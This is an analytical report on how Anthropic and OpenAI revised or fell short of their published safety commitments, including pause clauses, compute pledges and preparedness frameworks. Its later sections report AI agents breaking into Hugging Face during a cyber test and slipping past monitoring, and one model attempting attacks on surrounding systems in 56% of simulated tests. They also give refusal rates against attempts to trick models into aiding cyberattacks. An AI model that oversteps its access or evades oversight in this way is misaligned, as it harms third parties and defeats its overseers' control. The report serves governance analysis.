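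In April, Anthropic responded to readers who had found the text unclear. Its note on version 3.1 says that "we remain free to take measures such as pausing" in any circumstances the company thinks appropriate. The appendix to version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer in cases the scenarios don't cover. But every company is free to pause, and no outsider could show that Anthropic had failed to strongly consider it.

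Version 3.4 also changed the definition of a highly capable model, which Anthropic has found hard to define precisely. A model now qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also qualifies if AI progress as a whole has doubled in speed, or is expected to, plausibly because of automated research and in a way that seems likely to speed up progress further. Anthropic gives the example that if the effective computing power behind AI normally grows ninefold in a year, doubled progress would mean two years' growth in one, or 81-fold.

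Suppose a chip shortage would have cut that growth to threefold, and AI researchers brought it back up to ninefold. AI would have doubled the pace compared with a world without it, but this would not count because the overall pace would be no faster than usual. Anthropic argues that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady trend might stay steady. That is reasonable, but it means a company could automate much of its research before any promise to delay applied. The test of replacing all its researchers, by contrast, could catch a model that the original wording missed.

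The same version reduced the number of people inside Anthropic who can check its reports. Under version 3.0, all staff with regular clearance would see the unredacted text, which Anthropic cited as a safeguard against excessive redaction. Since July, it has promised the full text to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted one to the rest. Anthropic said it made the change because some information is sensitive and the company has grown.

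### Three explanations

In the policy, Anthropic attributes the change to "a collective action problem". Earlier versions aimed to make Anthropic's own models acceptably safe whatever other developers did, but the danger to society depends on what all developers do. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible companies would lose their ability to do safety research. This is indispensability reasoning, used to explain why a careful company can't promise to pause.

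Anthropic conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It did not claim that a rival had met the conditions of the old escape clause. To use that clause, Anthropic would have had to identify a specific competitor and threshold, both of which outsiders could have disputed, whereas rewriting the policy required only a forecast.

Jared Kaplan gave Time a blunter version. Landymore's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge* quotes him as saying that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He denied that this was a U-turn. In a longer extract that Mowshowitz reprints, Kaplan added that if Anthropic stopped when continuing was "not actually contributing any additional risk to the ecosystem", it would probably "lose relevance as an innovator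 who understands the frontier".

Kaplan's worry about losing relevance is indispensability reasoning. His claim about additional risk is closer to the excuse of Glover's chemical weapons scientist, that the harm will happen with or without him. Both could be true if Anthropic's models add nothing to the danger while its research reduces it. But Amodei accepts that Anthropic's lead speeds up the whole field, and a company that speeds up a dangerous race adds some risk.

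Karnofsky's account is the longest, and he puts other reasons first. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and says he began pushing for the change that February. He wrote that the revision was above all about "learning from design flaws and making improvements". He did not think the risk from current models was high, and said the poor prospects for regulation were not new.

He criticised Anthropic for deriving its future safeguards from what would make the risk low, without asking whether anyone could build them. Its higher safety levels seemed to require protecting models from state-backed hackers, perhaps within two years. He saw no way to do that except by pausing, possibly for years, or by slowing down nearly as much. Staff could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make small improvements and hope that the requirement did not apply soon. He also feared that the policy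 had drawn effort towards a few impressive measures against model theft and away from duller work on general security.

Everyone involved in the tests knew that if Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would force it to slow down. Karnofsky admitted that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, but he was glad to remove the pressure.

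Anthropic gave a related reason in its announcement, that the thresholds had turned out to be blurry. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time such studies ended. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would alarm governments and persuade other companies to act, but the evidence was too unclear to have that effect.

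A company with no competitors could also discover that its effort was misdirected or its thresholds were blurry, so citing these problems isn't indispensability reasoning. Either would be a good reason to write better goals and publish fuller assessments of risk. Anthropic also argued that the higher standards were difficult to meet, quoting a report by RAND, a research organisation, which says that the strictest level of security is "currently not possible". But under the old rule, a company that couldn't build the required safeguard had to stop. To conclude that it should drop the rule and not stop training, Anthropic had to believe that stopping would be worse. Karnofsky expressed that belief when he wrote that a slowdown might be right if the rest of the industry could be trusted to do the same.

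The test proposed for the invented company Harbor was whether it would have made the same change if its rival had released nothing. By that test, Anthropic's new reports and roadmap look like honest repairs, because Anthropic could have wanted them whatever its rivals did. Removing the pause commitment fails the test, judging by Karnofsky's own account of when a slowdown would make sense.

The commitment put pressure on the tests, because a company punished for honest findings will tend to produce dishonest ones. This is the best argument for removing it that doesn't depend on rivals. But Anthropic could have relieved the pressure by letting outsiders decide when a model had crossed a threshold. In response to a similar suggestion, Karnofsky said that suitable reviewers barely exist and that outside review is still an experiment. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic could help create suitable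 review organisations by committing to work with them. The new policy hasn't removed the pressure entirely, since Anthropic could still have to delay a model if it declares the model highly capable.

The early start of Karnofsky's campaign counts in his favour. On the day Anthropic published version 3.0, the US defence secretary threatened Amodei with the loss of a $200 million contract, and Landymore suggested that the timing couldn't be overlooked. But the threat didn't cause the change. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to relax its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, which the RSP doesn't cover, and Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, said that staff had been able to read early discussion of such a rewrite since January 2025.

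The same dates reflect less well on how Anthropic handled its promise. For a year, the person working on the policy thought its central commitment was a mistake. In that time Anthropic published two new versions that kept the commitment, and did not warn anyone that it was in doubt. Karnofsky has said he wished the change had come much faster. On Scanlon's view, Anthropic owed the people who relied on the promise a warning when doubts became serious, even if the company needed longer to agree on a replacement.

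### What the staff had told people

Anthropic's critics know that it always reserved the right to revise the RSP, but they object to what its employees said about the policy. Oliver Habryka, who has questioned the company about its promises for years, says that employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the RSP bound them to a mast, as Ulysses was bound so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. When he complained that Anthropic had broken its assurance about not pushing the frontier, employees disputed that such a promise existed, but told him that the RSP was an explicit commitment and that he should hold them to it. Some said that Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not withstand state-backed hackers.

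Those conversations were private, but Hubinger defended the RSP publicly in 2023, when someone complained that it didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. He replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the relevant sentence in bold, and said he was disappointed by such "exceedingly lazy takes". After Anthropic rewrote the policy, he said he had only claimed that it drew clear lines, not that Anthropic would never move them. He had always thought the approach depended on governments turning such policies into law, which he now considers extremely unlikely.

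Hubinger's defence accurately describes what he said. But the person he rebuked wanted to know when Anthropic would really stop. The honest answer in 2023 was that it would stop under those conditions unless it changed them first, and that exception was the most important part.

Of those inside Anthropic, Thomas came closest to agreeing with the critics. He thinks the new policy is better, and said the early versions were full of ambiguities about what a commitment was. But he also wrote that the original text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 gave "a much more ironclad view of these commitments" than now made sense. He called this "pretty poor judgement" and included himself among those who had acted poorly. When Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, accused Anthropic of using the commitments to recruit people who cared about safety, Thomas agreed that they had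 played some role. He disputed that they had weakened the case for regulation, saying Anthropic had hoped to show that such rules worked so that governments would adopt them.

Karnofsky accepts that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. Habryka and Thomas say that he himself was always consistent. He says in his defence that he never thought responsible companies should slow down alone, and he cites METR's escape clause as evidence. He was surprised by how few specific accounts he had seen of who promised what and who made important plans because of those promises.

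The escape clause supports him on what the inventors of such policies intended. It gives weaker support to Anthropic, whose first policy had a much narrower clause. Habryka says that employees told him at most that they might revise the policy as they learned more, and never that it depended on competitors adopting something similar. Another critic similarly said that people expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards with experience, but not to remove the structure that tied dangerous abilities to a pause. Thomas's answer about recruitment suggests that some people did choose their jobs partly on this basis.

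Karnofsky also explained why Anthropic didn't keep the old policy and use its escape clause if needed. He said that teams couldn't plan around two sets of goals, one achievable and one not. He also feared that invoking the clause wouldn't alarm anyone and would teach other companies that they could discard such commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. He thought an early, reasoned revision would set a better example. He may be right about the public's reaction, but an early revision can teach companies the same lesson sooner.

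More broadly, he argues against making promises under uncertainty. A rigid commitment makes it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later if it guessed the future correctly, but harder to do the right thing if it guessed badly. He thinks a unilateral pause could turn out to be right, and has a private document describing the circumstances that he thinks would call for one, but he has little confidence that anyone could turn them into a workable rule. However, a company under competitive pressure will judge most rigid rules to be mistaken once they start to constrain it, and so will an honest person who works there. In response to the worry that Anthropic could now revise anything at any time, he said that this revision had taken a year of hard work. That work did slow the change, but only insiders had a say in it.

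Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for announcing in advance that it would not keep its promises, but he still counted them as broken. He argued that a company whose commitment depends on others should say so from the start, and version 2.0 had presented its exception as a last resort. He now reads everything in the policy as a statement of intent and objects when employees still say "committed". He has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost. It is debatable whether Anthropic's later delay of at least six weeks is long enough to count.

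Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to abandon the old RSP, because it was unworkable and should never have been published. He would like Anthropic to stop scaling and campaign for a pause, but not because of the RSP, since Anthropic would then look as though it had taken itself out of the race by accident and now wanted to hold others back. He still thinks that people who break promises should be accountable for it, even when breaking them is the better choice. This is probably the fairest reading of the episode, and it is compatible with most of what Karnofsky says.

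Williams and Freund, of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, were at first rather negative about the change but became more positive. They saw three options. Anthropic could pause when it lacked the safeguards and fall behind. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its extra risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks, which they preferred. They valued the new reports because these cover models that Anthropic uses only internally, and because no other frontier company explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. But Anthropic still sets its own goals and assesses its own work.

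They also expect the loss of the pause commitment to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they fear that other companies will weaken their own policies without publishing more in return. They worried less than others partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, a defence that Scanlon's unreliable friend could also use. Chris Painter of METR welcomed the emphasis on public reporting but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm.

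Several critics asked why, if coordination was the problem, Anthropic had not campaigned harder for it. One complained that Amodei had spent years disparaging the idea of a pause and was now treating the lack of political support for one as if no one could change it. Williams and Freund said more mildly that Anthropic's efforts fell short of what its own reasoning called for. Amodei's later calls for binding rules and a slower pace partly answer this objection, but they came months after Anthropic had dropped the commitment.

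### The smaller lapses

Anthropic explained its earlier lapses quite differently, hardly mentioning competitors. It found four in its review of October 2024. Besides the late tests and the missing techniques, staff had replaced some provisional tests of a model's ability to act on its own with better ones without updating the policy, which arguably required an update. The tests in one area had also not been designed to give the promised warning while a model was still a sixfold scale-up away from the danger level. Anthropic said that nobody yet knew how to measure such a margin with confidence.

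These are believable mistakes by people trying out a new system, and Anthropic reported them itself. In three of the four cases, though, it responded by changing or clarifying the rule. Only the missing techniques led mainly to a change in practice. The two lessons it drew were that its policies needed more flexibility and that it should track its compliance better.

Version 2.0 also removed an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards. Version 1.0 would have required them for a model that could copy itself and survive without human help, but under version 2.0 such a model would only prompt more tests and faster preparation. Anthropic explained that these abilities, at the levels it had first considered, did not justify the stricter safeguards. Because this claim is about the danger itself, outside experts could examine it without knowing anything about Google or OpenAI.

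The next change is harder to defend. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define each safety level before it reached the level below, so it would write the rules for ASL-4 before it had an ASL-3 model. Hubinger had relied on this promise in his argument that the policy could force a pause. Anthropic dropped it in version 2.1, on 31 March 2025, less than two months before first applying ASL-3. In the changelog, Anthropic called the old approach unnecessarily complex because dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards.

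Anthropic disclosed the removal in the changelog, but the summary on its web page mentions only the replacement. On the day Claude Opus 4 came out, a journalist asked about the missing definition, and a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated". The company later pointed out that it had defined the abilities that would require ASL-4. However, it had not defined the early-warning tests that the original promise also covered. Karnofsky has since described the goals associated with ASL-4 as "daunting and abstract", which suggests that complexity was only part of the problem.

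Anthropic changed its rules on theft by insiders on 14 May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4. It argued that ASL-3 didn't need to cover sophisticated or state-compromised employees. The biological danger it had in mind came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and they were more likely to get one by defeating its safeguards than through theft. It also argued that few employees could steal a model. For AI that does research, it worried about sabotage by the model itself, which doesn't require theft.

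This is a serious argument, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it a year before the deadline. Karnofsky later gave another explanation, which was that some people had believed ASL-3 would stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing a model. He thought this was "an unrealistic goal for the amount of time we ended up having". Anthropic had so little time because it wasn't willing to hold the model back until the protection was ready. Karnofsky addresses whether it should have paused to meet such a goal by referring readers to his case against slowing down unilaterally.

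## OpenAI's commitments and the reasons given for departing from them

Anthropic defended removing its pause commitment in long essays, and its staff argued about the removal in public. OpenAI has usually given shorter explanations for changes to its commitments, and sometimes none. Most of the evidence about OpenAI's reasoning comes from company posts, the founders' emails and the wording of its rules.

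### A board vote on dangerous releases

On 20 November 2015, three weeks before OpenAI's public announcement, Altman emailed Musk a plan for running it. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and researchers' employment contracts would mention the rule. Musk's reply dealt only with the legal structure. OpenAI (2024) published the exchange during Musk's lawsuit.

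The plan was set out in a private email that outsiders could not rely on, so it wasn't a commitment. It isn't clear that the rule was ever added to the bylaws. OpenAI's later practice gives the board less power. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. If the board's consent were required, it could block a release by doing nothing, but with only oversight it has to notice a problem and act.

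Helen Toner, a director until November 2023, said in 2024 that the board learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Few people think ChatGPT endangered humanity in 2022, so Altman's rule probably wouldn't have covered it. But directors can't decide in time whether a release is dangerous if they hear of it afterwards. OpenAI doesn't seem to have explained publicly why it chose oversight.

### From non-profit to for-profit

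OpenAI promised at its founding to be a non-profit, but in March 2019 it created a for-profit company inside the non-profit, with a cap on what investors could earn. OpenAI (2024) explained that by early 2017 the founders had realised that building AGI would take billions of dollars a year, mostly for computing power. The non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, far short of the $1 billion it had announced.

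That cost is a reason to change the structure only if OpenAI had to build AGI itself. The founders' emails show why they thought it did. In July 2017 Sutskever wrote to Musk that OpenAI needed the best AI results each year and an "overwhelming hardware advantage". He thought that with enough money it had "a real chance at setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". Nine days later Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He predicted that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work, and suggested that this might be "another reason to change course". Brockman agreed and proposed a for-profit from 2018. This comes close to indispensability reasoning, since the founders wanted to be first so that they could shape how AGI arrived, but OpenAI emphasised the cost in its public account.

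The cap on returns was partly a safety promise. OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023) that the cap removed an incentive to seek unlimited profits and risk releasing something catastrophically dangerous. In May 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI would drop the cap. He said it had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not with many strong companies in the field. Competition makes unlimited profits less likely, but it also increases the pressure to release things early, which was the danger the cap addressed.

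Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured. The statement was too general for anyone to enforce even with that word.

OpenAI has openly cited competition as a reason for secrecy. In a 2016 email to Musk, Sutskever wrote that it was "totally OK to not share the science" as OpenAI got closer to building AI, because he feared that someone unscrupulous with more hardware would use open research to build unsafe AI. Musk replied, "Yup." When OpenAI withheld the size and training methods of GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave both safety and the competitive landscape as reasons. By then it was protecting its position against ordinary competitors as well as guarding against careless ones.

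### The promise to stop competing

In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles. It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project.

This clause is close to the opposite of indispensability reasoning. In the Charter, OpenAI accepted that its own participation could add to the danger, because late-stage development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". In the earlier example of two careful labs, if one withdrew, the other could keep its pledge without fear of losing, and the risk would be 8% instead of 12%. OpenAI also said it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others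 build safe AGI.

In the Charter's section on technical leadership, OpenAI also wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy alone would not be enough. This belief usually leads to racing, but the two principles are compatible if OpenAI stays at the frontier until a careful rival is about to succeed and then gives up its place.

OpenAI left the trigger to be set in case-by-case agreements, but suggested as a typical condition "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". A tight race may not meet this condition. Suppose three careful companies each have an independent 30% chance of building AGI within two years. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 66%, so AGI is probably close, but no single project has a better-than-even chance. The clause would then not apply when time for precautions is shortest. It also doesn't apply if OpenAI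 is ahead or judges the leading rival to be careless. In the earlier example, the two labs that each overestimated the other's risk could both have signed such a clause and kept racing.

At least one commentator has argued that OpenAI should now honour the clause by surrendering the race to Anthropic, citing Anthropic's safety culture and Constitutional AI. Feedbagel's *OpenAI's Charter Commitment to Surrender AGI Race to Safety-Focused Competitors* summarises the post. Anthropic is a natural candidate, but sharing the lead with OpenAI doesn't mean it is about to build AGI first, and nobody has shown that it has a better-than-even chance of building it within two years. OpenAI could also point to Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment. OpenAI probably came closest to joining forces with a safety-minded rival in November 2023, when its board offered Anthropic a merger and Amodei turned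 it down.

OpenAI invited people to rely on the Charter clause. *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited it as part of a structure that aligned the company's incentives with a good outcome. In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles without the clause (Euronews, 2026), but the Charter was still on its website in late June. If the new principles replaced the Charter, OpenAI openly removed a duty before it could take effect; otherwise, the duty still stands.

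Altman's explanation that month was about AGI in general. He wrote on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things", and that the solution was to share the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring. In November OpenAI wrote that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power" and, in a passage of the same post quoted by Mint, said it preferred an ecosystem where many companies can succeed to a race with one winner. This is a coherent reason to abandon a promise to help one project win. It also reverses OpenAI's 2018 view that competition threatened safety, and the company hasn't explained how it now regards that threat.

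### A fifth of the computing power

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, led by Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI far more capable than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date".

OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured "to date", to be used over four years, so the amount was fixed. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, it owed the team 20, or 5 a year on an even schedule. If the company later used 500 units a year, the team's share would be 1%. Even so, Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to the promised amount and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. That month Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote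 on X that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do.

A few months later, Altman described the pledge as a commitment to spend at least 20% of OpenAI's computing resources on safety efforts across the whole company. This sounds more generous because the base is no longer fixed at 2023 levels, but it is easier to satisfy. Work on making current chatbots refuse harmful requests would count, whereas the 2023 team had a much harder and more distant problem. OpenAI hasn't published figures that would let outsiders check either version. It never promised to spread the computing power evenly over the four years, which run until July 2027. But it dissolved the team that was to use the computing power, and it hasn't publicly explained the reported shortfall,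 by pointing to rivals or otherwise.

### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. In its agreement with the White House, the company had promised to test its models before release. Under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, it also had to check each new frontier model for catastrophic risks.

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed these checks into one week to meet a launch date it had already chosen, and had invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. A member of the team responsible told the newspaper that a week had been enough to complete the tests but was not the best way to do them. OpenAI denied cutting corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its staff. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives had wanted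 to launch before Google's event.

Neither promise specified how long the tests should take, so rushing them in a week didn't break either promise if the tests were sound. OpenAI rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion, the danger that a model could manipulate people's beliefs, and its rules allowed the release of medium-risk models. OpenAI denied departing from its commitments, so it gave no reason for doing so. The motive in the press reports was to beat Google to an announcement, which doesn't depend on Google being less careful.

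The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports in 2025 that OpenAI had shortened its safety reviews considerably since GPT-4. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it could now improve models more often with less new training, so it needed automated tests that could keep up, with slower expert studies when the Safety Advisory Group asked for them. This is a reasonable way to test many similar models, but OpenAI chooses how often it releases models and could have kept the longer tests and released fewer.

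### Adjusting to a careless rival

The second version of the Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, has a section on "marginal risk" that allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards in response to other companies. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that another frontier developer has a system at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. It may then change its own requirements in that area, but only if:

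- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support this claim.

OpenAI's summary, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes the trigger as a rival's release of a system. The framework itself also covers a system that a rival has developed but not released, which outsiders could hardly check. However, the rival must already have the system, whereas Anthropic's 2024 exception also covered one that was about to pass a threshold.

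OpenAI argues that an unprotected system elsewhere limits how much good its own safeguards can do, presumably because someone it refuses can go to the rival. Suppose an attacker makes one attempt with OpenAI's model and one with a rival's, and needs only one to succeed. If OpenAI blocks 90% of attempts and the rival independently blocks 50%, the attacker succeeds 55% of the time. If OpenAI lowered its rate to 51%, it would still be more protective than the rival, but the attacker would succeed 74.5% of the time. The condition on overall risk should rule out that reduction. If the rival blocks nothing, the attacker succeeds whatever OpenAI does, so OpenAI could lower its own safeguards almost to nothing and still meet the condition. On a strict reading, the clause permits a large cut only when a rival has practically no protection.

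OpenAI, however, decides for itself what counts as a meaningful increase in risk. The requirement to stay more protective than the careless rival was supposed to "avoid a race to the bottom on safety". It does keep OpenAI from becoming the least protective company, but several companies with the same clause could all settle just above the least protective one.

The framework also has a less conspicuous provision without these conditions. Whenever the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. In principle, the group could accept weaker safeguards because a dangerous rival model was already available, and OpenAI would not have to announce this.

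The adjustment clause is an open revision, since OpenAI explained it on the day it took effect. OpenAI claims that in some circumstances a weaker safeguard would do little extra harm. This is closer to the excuse of Glover's scientist than to indispensability reasoning, since OpenAI doesn't claim there that it must lead or that the world is safer with its models on sale.

In a footnote to the framework, OpenAI acknowledged that its new capability and safeguards reports parallel Anthropic's RSP. This acknowledgment is stronger evidence for the "race to the top" than resemblance alone, though OpenAI again adopted a kind of report.

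In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, the category in which GPT-4o had scored highest. It argued that persuasion needed society-wide solutions and did not fit its definition of severe harm, which covers disasters on about the same scale as Anthropic's catastrophic risks. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this "entirely unpersuasive". He accepted that society has a part to play but did not think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility, and he noted that the old Critical level described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief. When he put the argument to OpenAI's own model o3, its answer was that the argument was "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing". OpenAI's reason did not involve rivals, so critics could dispute it on its merits.

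### Astra at the Critical level

The framework's strictest rule applies to Critical models. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. OpenAI must "halt further development" of such a model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 OpenAI had no such standard, and wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. In May 2026 it published a separate document on its legal duties and confirmed that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

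On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it was still developing. It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model was Critical. Astra had built one chain of attacks that broke out of a protected browser and another that gave an ordinary user full control of an operating system. Two days later OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, and its *Safety overview* (2026) called it the most capable model the company had "ever broadly deployed".

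Whether OpenAI followed its rule depends on what it means to specify safeguards. The company could say that it only had to halt until it had a standard, that it set one within days, and that it stopped any work that fell short, including some training for two weeks. It had also not yet found that the model was Critical. But *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, says that OpenAI had "defined and started implementing" its stronger requirements, while some training and evaluation of Astra was already proceeding under them. A critic could fairly say that the rule required a complete halt in the meantime. OpenAI seems to have followed the rule's purpose more closely than its wording.

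The missing framework update is a clearer shortfall. It isn't quite a breach, because OpenAI had written only that it "expected" to revise the framework first, but the wording gave readers reason to think that a Critical standard would exist before a Critical model did. Instead, OpenAI worked out its requirements in the same weeks it tested Astra against them, and published them in blog posts. It gave no reason for this order. It may have been surprised, since it reached its August conclusion after only a few days of tests.

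OpenAI defended the release by pointing to Astra's safeguards. When it tested attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That left about one in twelve for other filters to catch. In simulated tests that tempted models to attack surrounding systems, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI initially gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities. It never invoked the adjustment clause or cited a careless rival, although Astra was the most obvious occasion so far to do so.

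OpenAI did make a similar argument about users, writing in August that such models should help defenders find weaknesses "before attackers do". In November it released GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, researchers used it to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, which Mozilla has begun to fix. That gives the argument some support, though the same ability would help an attacker who got hold of the model.

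### New rules after the Hugging Face breach

The attack that alarmed Amodei happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards it used in its products would have prevented the attack. It also admitted that it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every test in which models used tools.

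OpenAI had anticipated something like this in its 2025 framework, which listed among the dangers of a High-level cyber model that it might evade the isolation and monitoring meant to contain it. The framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour before "large-scale internal deployment" of such a model, but it didn't make clear whether a test counted as deployment.

In its post of 18 August, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework so that one set of safeguards would cover both training and release. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) both reported this as a rewrite. OpenAI cited the breach, Astra's abilities and the speed of its own research as its reasons. Under new requirements that took effect at once, OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if monitors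 flag a serious violation and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. This matches the percentage in the 2023 pledge, but the two aren't comparable because the monitoring is for current models and the pledge was for research on much stronger ones. Still, OpenAI was willing to devote a large amount of computing power to monitoring once it had an incident to answer for.

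These changes add duties, so they aren't lapses. But OpenAI gave no date for the new framework and appears not to have published it by the end of November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes the company's precautions at each stage, from isolated research environments to monitoring after release. Until OpenAI puts these precautions into the framework, outsiders can't easily tell which are commitments and which are current practice.

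### Reasons about rivals, other reasons and silence

| Promise or plan | Departure | OpenAI's stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Board consent for dangerous releases (2015) | Leadership decides, board oversees | None found |
| Non-profit (2015) | For-profit arm in 2019, end of the profit cap in 2025 | Cost of computing; many strong competitors |
| Stop competing with a careful project (2018) | Missing from the 2026 principles | None specific; share AGI so that nobody dominates |
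| 20% of computing for long-term safety (2023) | Reportedly never delivered to the team | None for the shortfall; a broader reading of the pledge |
| Tests before release (2023) | Reportedly one week for GPT-4o | Denied cutting corners |
| Tracking of persuasion (2023) | Ended in 2025 | Does not fit the definition of severe harm |
| Safeguards whatever rivals do (2023) | Adjustment clause in 2025 | A careless rival raises the risk anyway |
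| Updated framework before a Critical model (2025) | Astra came first | None |

OpenAI has publicly cited rivals' carelessness only to justify the adjustment clause, which it has not announced using. It argued that matching a lower standard might do little harm, and did not claim that it needed to stay ahead. That claim appears most clearly in the founders' private 2017 emails about the for-profit and in the Charter's principle about the cutting edge. When OpenAI dropped the profit cap and withheld the details of GPT-4, it cited competition but did not claim that its competitors were more dangerous.

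OpenAI's reasons for ending persuasion tracking were unrelated to rivals, so outsiders can assess them without knowing anything about another company. The same is true of its omission of the Charter clause, as far as Altman's remarks about sharing AGI explain it. OpenAI has given no explanation comparable to Kaplan's or Karnofsky's at Anthropic for departing from its computing pledge or updating its framework late. This doesn't show that OpenAI lacked a good reason or that indispensability reasoning was its real motive.

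## Evidence that concerned leaders keep more promises

OpenAI and Anthropic have both fallen short of their promises, but that doesn't show that leaders who fear AI are less reliable than leaders who don't. There are good reasons to expect fearful leaders to be more reliable, and some evidence supports this.

### Why fear might help

A leader who fears a catastrophe wants the safeguard for its own sake, and staff who share that fear may protest, resign or talk to journalists if the leader drops it. An executive who thinks the danger is hype will see the same safeguard as paperwork and probably cut it when time is short. A company that has won customers and recruits by seeming careful also loses more when people catch it breaking its word than one that never claimed to be careful.

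The evidence on whether staff hold leaders to their promises is mixed. When Jan Leike complained publicly about how OpenAI treated his safety team, Altman conceded that he was right. Leike could make that complaint only because OpenAI had a safety team, but his protest didn't save it. In October 2026 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz mentioned in *AI #189* that OpenAI had fired three safety employees, without saying why. Anthropic's staff could read early discussion of the RSP rewrite for about a year before the company removed the pause commitment. People who join Anthropic presumably accept that a careful company should be at the frontier, so an argument for staying there was likely to persuade them. Such staff are probably a better check on carelessness than on indispensability reasoning.

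### The White House scores

The most detailed comparison of promise-keeping covers the voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House starting in July 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that signed. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. For example, the commitment to protect models from theft became three questions, about secure storage, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees can access the model.

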